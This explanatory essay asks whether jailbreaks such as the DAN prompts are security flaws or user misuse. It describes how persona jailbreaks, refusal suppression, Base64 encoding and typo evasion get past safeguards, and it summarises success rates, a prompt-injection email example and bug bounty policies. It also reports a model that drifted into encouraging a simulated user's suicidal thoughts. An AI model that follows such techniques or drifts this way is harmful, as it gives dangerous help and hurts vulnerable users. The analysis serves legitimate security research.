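# Jailbreak prompts such as DAN: security flaw or user responsibility?

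## What a jailbreak is, and what it would mean to call it a security flaw

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model so that it does something its safeguards exist to prevent. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to written input with text and sometimes actions. Its safeguards include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests; classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or replies they classify as dangerous; limits on who may use the model; and monitoring of how people use it. The best-known jailbreaks are the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, in which the user asks ChatGPT to play a character that has no rules. Jailbreaks that use a character or role are called persona jailbreaks.

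Some people think a jailbreak prompt exposes a security flaw, which the company behind the model ought to repair like any other. Others think the customer is misusing a product and is responsible for what follows. The view people take affects whether a company pays the person who reports a jailbreak, whether the jailbreak gets an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and whom a court holds liable when somebody gets hurt.

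### How a chat model receives its instructions

When a furniture shop puts a chat assistant on its website, the company that trained the underlying model is the provider. The shop is the deployer, which builds the model into its own service and decides what the model can access, such as the stock list or customers' orders. The shopper who types a question is the user. When someone uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site, OpenAI is both provider and deployer.

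The provider teaches the model its rules during safety training, before the shop buys access. The shop adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions (be polite, discuss only furniture, never promise a refund) that its software places before whatever the shopper types. When the shopper sends a message, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one sequence, with markers that label each part by role. The model computes which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

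Nothing in that loop checks who is authorized to give which instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can pass a visitor's input to a database separately from the command, and the database engine will then never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation and processes both the shop's instructions and the shopper's message as text from which to predict the next token.

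The role markers help less than one might expect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that read a model's internal activity to see which role it assigns to a piece of text. They found that models go by how the text sounds rather than by its label. Text that imitated a trusted role looked, internally, like text from that role, and the degree of confusion, measured before the model had produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that when the researchers in the same study reworded the imitations to keep their meaning but lose the trusted style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

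The provider's own rules are similarly soft. A file permission on an office computer is code that runs at every request, and no choice of words gets around it, whereas a rule that a model has learned is only a tendency. Training on examples of refusal adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse requests of that kind, but a request that looks different enough may not trigger a refusal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes the general point that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often hard to identify precisely and yet can be easy to exploit. Chance also plays a part. Kumari notes in *Explained*, a Business Standard article of November 2026, that a prompt which fails once may produce a different result when the user changes or repeats it.

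Some safeguards are outside the model. If the shop never connects its assistant to the payment system, no prompt will make the assistant issue a refund. A classifier is also outside the model, but it is usually another trained model with its own learned tendencies.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the same single stream of text as jailbreaking, and people often use the two terms interchangeably. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, tried to preserve its separate meaning in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024; also in his collected series *Prompt injection*, 2025). He wrote that jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application built on top of the model. Prompt injection works because the application joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions,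 and by his definition an attack that doesn't rely on this is not prompt injection.

His favourite example is an assistant that reads and sends email for its owner. An outsider sends the owner a message containing an instruction to forward the latest sales figures. When the owner asks for help with the inbox, the assistant sends the figures out. The owner loses the data despite having done nothing wrong. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its builders can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

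In a jailbreak, the user gets an AI assistant to break its provider's rules and receives the result. For example, a shopper might talk a furniture shop's assistant into explaining how to make a weapon. In the most serious prompt injections, an outsider works against the user. A stranger might plant an instruction in a product review that makes the assistant give away another customer's address when it summarises the reviews.

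Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a good deal, as Willison conceded. A shopper who gets the assistant to drop the shop's furniture-only rule has combined untrusted text with a trusted prompt. Willison defines that as prompt injection, though many people would call it a jailbreak. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a prompt injection can serve as a jailbreak, and jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection. Promptfoo, a software vendor, complains in its guide *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* that security teams often confuse the two, and the security organisation OWASP groups them together in its 2025 list of the main risks in language-model applications.

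Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal one unlocks a wide range with a single technique. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in May that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a universal jailbreak got a model to produce forbidden material on cyberattacks for every query the testers tried.

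### What counts as a vulnerability

Security engineers have no single definition of a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen from the institute's publications. The narrower ones require a possible failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone could read, change or block what they have no right to. Others require only a weakness in a system's design or internal controls that someone could use to violate its security policy. One covers any software mistake that permits unintended behaviour, and a jailbreak would easily meet that definition.

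The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) matter more in practice, because the program runs CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Their definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

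If a person at home persuades a chatbot to explain how to make an illegal drug, the first half of the definition barely applies. He has read nobody's files, the model is unchanged for the next customer, and the service still runs. Calling this a breach of confidentiality, because the provider had withheld the recipe and he had no right to read it, stretches the term to cover facts that may be in any chemistry library. The second half of the definition fits better, because the provider had a policy against such answers and built a control to enforce it, and he got past the control. It is still an open question whether a policy about what a model may write is a *security* policy at all, or only a condition of use.

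Several of the program's rules support the first reading. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, the organisations that assign catalogue numbers should agree, so an AI company can largely settle the matter for its own models. These organisations may not reject a case solely because the technology is AI, and if they cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, they should err on the side of assigning a number. Physical attacks normally fall outside the catalogue, but they are included when the attacker defeats a product's specific defence against them, such as erasing its data after too many failed logins. That rule covers only physical attacks, but by analogy, defeating a provider's safeguard against dangerous answers would also count as a vulnerability.

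Other rules of the program weigh against counting a jailbreak as a security flaw. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. Nor, as a rule, should the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection", and a classifier that guesses whether a request is dangerous looks very much like imperfect detection. The program makes an exception where the technique is fundamentally ineffective, and there is some evidence on whether jailbreak defences are. Willison reviewed an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success originally reported for the majority was near zero. A provider's combined safeguards may hold up better than a research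 prototype. Kumari reports that in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, by the company's own figures.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attackers' goals by the property they seek to violate. The OECD's summary lists these properties as availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI, which produces text or images, NIST added what Cisco describes as a fourth objective, "misuse violations", in which an attacker uses the model's abilities for harmful ends. The drug recipe belongs in this fourth category, which NIST would probably not have needed if such cases fitted the other three.

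Prompt injection is much easier to call a security flaw. When an outsider's email makes an assistant reveal its owner's sales figures, that is plainly a breach of confidentiality.

### The two positions

The case for calling a jailbreak a security flaw is that it defeats a safeguard the provider built, tested and relies on when offering a powerful model to the public. If anyone can switch the safeguard off by typing a paragraph, it is broken, and the user's bad intentions are no excuse, because the safeguard exists to stop people with bad intentions. Only the provider can retrain the model, change its classifiers or watch for new techniques across its whole user base, so on this view a provider that ignores a working jailbreak is neglecting its product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement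 a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Ordinary software security uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publication, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such reports. In the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, the NCSC and AISI explored how far these practices apply to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses could be a useful strategy.

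The opposing view is that a provider should take reasonable care, as makers of other general-purpose tools do, and that a user who deliberately gets around the safeguards is responsible for the result. The user asked for the text on purpose, perhaps after many attempts, and received only text, not access to anyone's account or data. Harm follows only if someone acts on that text, and the law already deals with people who make drugs or write threats. We do not call a word processor defective because someone types a blackmail letter on it. The text may also add little to what the user could find elsewhere. In March 2024 Willison knew of no real case in which a jailbreak had enabled a crime that would otherwise have been out of reach. He thought the most common risk was the "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into an embarrassing reply and publishes the picture. Stricter safeguards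 also burden honest users. When the US government acted against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak in June 2026, the security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, replied that the prompts were defensive requests and that nobody could remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

The lack of a complete fix does not show that jailbreaks are the user's responsibility rather than a security flaw. Defenders of the user-responsibility view often point out that no provider can stop every jailbreak, which seems to be true so far. But David C doubts that anyone will ever fully stop prompt injection either, and he still treats it as a class of vulnerability. The CVE Program likewise tells its members to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. A better argument for user responsibility is that in the simple case there is no victim inside the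 system. That argument is weaker when the model is an agent, with tools that let it act as well as answer, because the same prompt can then have very different results than in a bare chatbot. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that one should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

### Four questions for comparing cases

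Because so much depends on the setting, comparing jailbreaks case by case is easier than classifying them all as flaws or all as misuse. Four questions show how they differ.

1. Whose rule did the user break? It may be the provider's policy, the deployer's system prompt or the law. A shopper who gets the furniture assistant to write love poems has broken the shop's rule and no one else's, and the provider has little reason to treat that as a defect in its model.

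2. Who is harmed? A screenshot embarrasses a company. A leaked address harms a customer who typed nothing, and instructions for a crime may harm a stranger who has never used the product. The argument that the user answers for his own request works best when the harm stays with him.

3. What did the jailbreak add to what other available tools already allow? The usual name for this is capability gain, or uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, makes it one of the four factors in its framework for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic relied on the same comparison in June 2026, when it argued that other public models could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found, with no bypass at all. Any such claim needs a baseline. A skilled attacker with several models to hand gains less from one more than a beginner does.

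4. Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply? Sometimes it is the provider, through training or a better classifier. Often it is the deployer, who can withhold a tool. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, so that a model reading a stranger's email can do no more than the stranger could. Users are in a weaker position when the attack comes from outside. Willison objected when OpenAI left users of its Atlas browser to judge on which sites the agent could safely work while logged in, a burden he thought unfair to almost anyone. A user who writes the jailbreak himself could avoid the harm at no cost by leaving it unwritten, but neither company can count on that when it decides what to build.

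## The DAN prompts of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a content policy that ruled out hateful, violent, sexual and deceptive replies, and users soon began looking for ways around it. According to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), at first they often only had to ask the chatbot to ignore its rules. As OpenAI tightened its guidelines, users turned to role-play. Vice described one early prompt that had ChatGPT pretend to be a superintelligent AI helping a villain with tasks such as shoplifting and building explosives.

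An electrical engineering college student who posts on Reddit as u/walkerspider wrote the first DAN prompt that December. He had been reading the r/ChatGPT forum, where many people were making "evil" versions of the chatbot, and he wanted a neutral one that would not follow the restrictions. He told Getahun that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. Some of DAN's answers were silly, such as the claim that it could access human thoughts, but in others it considered the "context" behind Hitler's atrocities.

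### Versions, threats and motives

Dozens of Reddit users took up the idea. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT and a prompt stopped working, somebody posted a new one. The user u/SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, and DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM ("Simple DAN") followed on 7 February. Vice reported that by that day OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. The company declined to comment, so outsiders had to guess at its changes from ChatGPT's responses.

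Version 5.0 added a threat that the character would cease to exist if it refused too often. The character started with 35 tokens, meaning game points rather than fragments of text, and lost four for each refusal on ethical grounds, so it would run out at the ninth. The threat was fictional, since the user had no power to delete anything. SessionGloomy nevertheless claimed that the points could "scare" ChatGPT into saying almost anything. A simpler explanation is that the model continues a story, and a character who will die if it refuses is likely to give in.

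It is unclear how well DAN 5.0 worked. Its maker posted screenshots in which ChatGPT endorsed violence and discrimination and argued that the Earth looks purple from space. Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, tried to get help stealing candy from a gas station. ChatGPT readily took on the character and even seemed afraid, but it would not help with the theft. He counted about two Reddit comments reporting failure for each one reporting success. When Vice tried it, ChatGPT also played DAN but, still in character, refused to say the worst word it knew.

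People wrote DAN prompts for various reasons. SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was "a fun task" to see whether he could get past the filters and how popular his post would be. The user who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT and hoped to help programmers improve it. Vice countered that much of this supposed bias came from moderation meant to stop hate speech and conspiracy theories. Most of the makers Getahun interviewed agreed that some filters should exist but thought OpenAI's were too strict.

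Sean McGregor, the founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users were helping OpenAI build its guardrails by supplying examples. On that view, they were doing unpaid security testing, although OpenAI excludes DAN from its bug bounty. But they posted their prompts publicly, so anyone could copy one before OpenAI responded.

### Why playing a character works

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why such prompts work. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails, and the first is "competing objectives". Providers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay within safety rules. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying harmless-looking instructions or continuing the text implausibly. DAN creates both problems by giving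 many instructions on how the character behaves and by requiring replies to open with the character's name, after which a refusal in OpenAI's usual voice would be implausible.

Wei and colleagues isolated the two effects with simpler attacks on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In one attack, they told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement, and it gave forbidden answers to 22% of harmful requests. With a plain greeting instead, the figure fell to 6%. Another attack banned the usual wording of refusals and succeeded 25% of the time. A version with the rules reversed to encourage apologies never succeeded.

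The second failure is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its general abilities from far more, and more varied, text than its safety training contains, so it can understand kinds of requests it has never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example used Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself.

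Their main test ran 29 attacks and a control with no attack on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. It did not include DAN, but it included four popular role-play prompts of the same kind from a jailbreak-sharing website. The most effective of the four worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4. It never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained that model to refuse harmful role-play. The training was crude, since Claude refused even a harmless question inside one of these prompts. It also left Claude vulnerable to other attacks. Combinations of other techniques worked on Claude more than 80% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

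Where the prompt appears also matters. One of the four role-play prompts failed on every request when the researchers sent it to GPT-4 as a user message. When they put the same character in the system prompt, GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models they attacked, so they confirmed their two hypotheses only indirectly. Later work still usually starts from *Jailbroken*. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls its account prominent but notes that the specific reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the mismatched generalization hypothesis from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

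Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, could study the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B because anyone can download these models' weights. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the replies that fitted the role and treated the average as a point in a mathematical space. In all three models, the points varied most along a similar line, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. The helpful assistant that the models play by default was very close to the consultants' end.

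From this the researchers calculated an "Assistant Axis", the average activity of the default assistant minus the average activity of the other roles. To test whether it was related to jailbreaks, they used 1,100 pairs of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions when these were asked directly, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% when the persona came first. Pushing a model's activity towards the assistant end while it replied significantly reduced the harmful answers. Often the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when a user asked Llama, which was playing an eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts, whereas it had earlier suggested sabotage.

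Refusing seems to be partly a trait of the assistant character, and a persona prompt moves the model away from that character. However, this distance only partly explains harmful answers. In a further experiment, a model first played a role and then received a harmful question. Its distance from the assistant character in the first reply correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers in the second. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

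Lu and colleagues also tried a defence, which they call activation capping. If h is the model's activity at some layer, v the direction of the axis and τ a chosen minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is. If it falls below τ, the formula raises it back to τ; otherwise nothing changes. With the best settings on Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Persona jailbreaks had worked about two-thirds of the time or more, so many would still succeed after a cut of that size.

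The part of the study most relevant to users' responsibility involved no jailbreak. The researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI itself. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user in distress. A real person in that position would not have been trying to bypass the model's safeguards. Because the users were simulated and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, the study does not show how often this happens to customers. It does suggest that some of the behaviour people blame on jailbreakers occurs because providers' training ties models too loosely to their default character.

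### A year of prompts in circulation

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the fullest record of the DAN period in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' own labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

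Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining them for more than 100 days. The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, which they called "communities". The earliest large group consisted of the original DAN and its close variants, and circulated from 8 January to 11 October 2023. Small groups typically lasted about 42 days, whereas those with more than nine prompts lasted 208 days on average, perhaps because people keep sharing prompts that work.

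To measure how often the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues chose five from each of the 11 largest families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI prohibited, 390 in total. They then put each question to a model five times with each of the 55 prompts, which produced 107,250 test samples. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question, for instance by giving steps for building a network of hijacked computers instead of just explaining what one is.

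The average jailbreak success rate on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT then, was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. GPT-4 resisted jailbreaks no better. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. These averages need careful interpretation because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the supposedly forbidden questions without a jailbreak. Dolly, Databricks' open model, answered 85.7% of them without one. Some DAN makers had told Getahun that unrestricted open models would soon make the argument obsolete, and in Dolly's case they were right within months.

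A prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, so the researchers also tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, even though Reddit users had noticed patching since February. Shen and colleagues tested the versions that OpenAI sold to developers, however, and the ChatGPT website may have had extra filters. By November most of the prompts had stopped working. The model would not even add one and one when the question was inside a blocked prompt, so the researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. Any such safeguard was easy to evade, since random typos in 10% of the words raised the best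 success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

Both sides of the responsibility dispute can use these results. OpenAI could evidently disable dozens of public prompts with one update, which no user could do, yet prompts that anyone could read on Reddit had worked for months before that. But a provider has no precise way to recognise a persona jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary ones that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter broad enough to catch reworded jailbreaks will also block some harmless requests for stories.

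### Publicly known techniques in 2026

OpenAI now has more layers of defence than it had in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI still trains its GPT-5.6 models to refuse, but it also screens replies as they are generated, can hold high-risk requests for review by a more capable model, and looks for patterns of misuse across accounts. A persona prompt that stops the model from refusing may therefore still fail at a later layer. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also block or delay legitimate requests during the GPT-5.6 preview.

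In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well such defences hold up against techniques that anyone can look up. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few from the researchers themselves. The techniques include personas, fictional framings, appeals to false authority, encodings and follow-up messages. The researchers adapted the techniques rather than copying prompts word for word, because they expected providers to have blocked the widely shared wordings.

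The researchers combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The test set had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, even if it failed in the others. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area, then tested only those that did well on larger sets.

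| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

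The totals depend on how many attacks the researchers tried, so they are not a count of all the weaknesses in a model. The proportions are more informative. 77% of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and are most useful for comparing models. Timm and colleagues used an automated grader. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed almost a quarter of the successes and rarely counted a failure as a success, so the real totals may be higher.

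I take the gap between the models to be the strongest evidence so far that jailbreaks are partly a matter of engineering.

 

According to Timm and colleagues, developers of the weaker models could fix these vulnerabilities with methods that other developers already use and have described publicly. A provider whose model can be jailbroken by a $58 search therefore cannot easily claim that nobody knows how to stop such attacks. The difference between models also affects everyone else, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

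A clean result in this test is "not a certificate of safety", according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The researchers used only fixed prompts. They left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack to its responses, which require more resources but can work better on well-defended models.

Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to look for vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported, which may be one reason why FAR.AI found nothing in July. OpenAI also used more than 700,000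 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts had found one, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Finding it took them six hours, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix.

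Six hours of expert work is still a much higher barrier than copying a paragraph from Reddit. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers eventually broke every system they tried. He found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, and credited the gains to investment in defences.

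### Was DAN harmless?

A common defence of the DAN prompts is that they produced only text that anyone could have found elsewhere. This was true of much of what people posted in early 2023. Slurs, conspiracy theories and praise of dictatorship were easy to find online, where ChatGPT had learned them. DAN was also a poor research tool, because the prompt told the model to make up whatever it did not know. For some of OpenAI's forbidden uses, the jailbreak added nothing. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying when Shen and colleagues asked directly, and slightly fewer when they used a jailbreak.

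The defence is weaker for crime. GPT-3.5 answered 0.7% of the questions about fraud without a jailbreak and 63.2% with one, averaged over all 11 families of prompts. For malware the figure rose from 8.7% to 64%. The jailbreaks got people answers that ChatGPT would otherwise have withheld. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested whether those people could have got the same help from a search engine. Both counted answers without measuring what someone could do with them. Willison said in March 2024 that he knew of no crime made possible by a jailbreak. That is some evidence that the gain was small, but a fraudster has no reason to report which tools he used.

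Some text also does harm without containing anything new. A racist message can hurt the person who receives it even if similar messages exist elsewhere, and a chatbot can write hundreds, each addressed to a different person. Invented medical advice can hurt the user. When Shen and colleagues asked about unexplained joint pain using a prompt from a family that demands profanity, the model told the user to take painkillers or perhaps cut off his arms. A user could mistake the first suggestion for real medical advice, though few would follow the second.

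The claim that DAN was harmless is therefore fairly plausible for most of what ChatGPT produced in early 2023, but we should not extend it to persona jailbreaks in general, because what a persona unlocks depends on what the model can do. Earlier researchers found that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, which gave some protection, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 likewise seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. Half of FAR.AI's requests were technical, and outside experts reviewed these to make sure they had little legitimate use, although the experts disagreed about some on chemistry and explosives. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave detailed answers to many of these technical requests. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, or how much they would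 have helped someone with a search engine.

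## What companies' bug bounty programmes accept and refuse

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025), about four months after the first DAN prompt appeared. It ran the programme through Bugcrowd, a website that manages bounties for companies, and at first paid at most $20,000 for a flaw. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks and gave "DAN and related prompts" as its example. It also refused reports of a model saying bad things, explaining how to do bad things or writing malicious code.

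OpenAI's reason was that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Solving them often takes substantial research, so the company asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. It still offered safe harbour, a promise of legal protection, to anyone who studied such problems within the rules. It also made an exception for prompts with a directly verifiable effect on the security of its services. For example, researchers could earn a reward for breaking out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where ChatGPT runs code, but not for getting it to run code inside.

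That October, Google (2023) published criteria for flaws in its own AI products, based mostly on whether a flaw harmed anyone besides the attacker. Google would pay for a hidden prompt injection that changed a victim's account, but not for forbidden or false content that users generated in their "own session", and it named jailbreaks as an example. It also declined to pay for harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting an answer that was available online.

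A year later, Google wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it had received more than 140 reports about generative AI and paid over $50,000 in rewards. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in Google's other programmes. Many researchers had asked Google to include jailbreaks, and it gave three reasons for not doing so. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Any model may also have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible. Google nevertheless acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and planned to give selected researchers grants to study them.

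Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme in October 2025 but continued to exclude jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, asked people to report unsafe content through each product's feedback function, because it records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need for retraining. Google argued in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* that a reward programme is not "the right format" for such issues. The top standard reward of $20,000 was for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injection among the exclusions, but an injection that has this effect on a victim seems to qualify, because Google pays for the damage, whichever technique the attacker used.

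### Programmes that pay for jailbreaks

Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks since 2024. Its maximum reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and later $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays for new universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Participants receive the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced one. Anthropic chooses participants from applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

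OpenAI runs similar programmes privately. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models and raised the reward to $50,000.

OpenAI offers more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical flaws in its software, three years after declaring jailbreaks unsuited to a bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November the base reward for critical vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT has been up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can earn up to $100,000 before bonuses.

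OpenAI's public programmes still exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI's examples are ones that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm, but only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition similar to the one that ruled out DAN in 2023.

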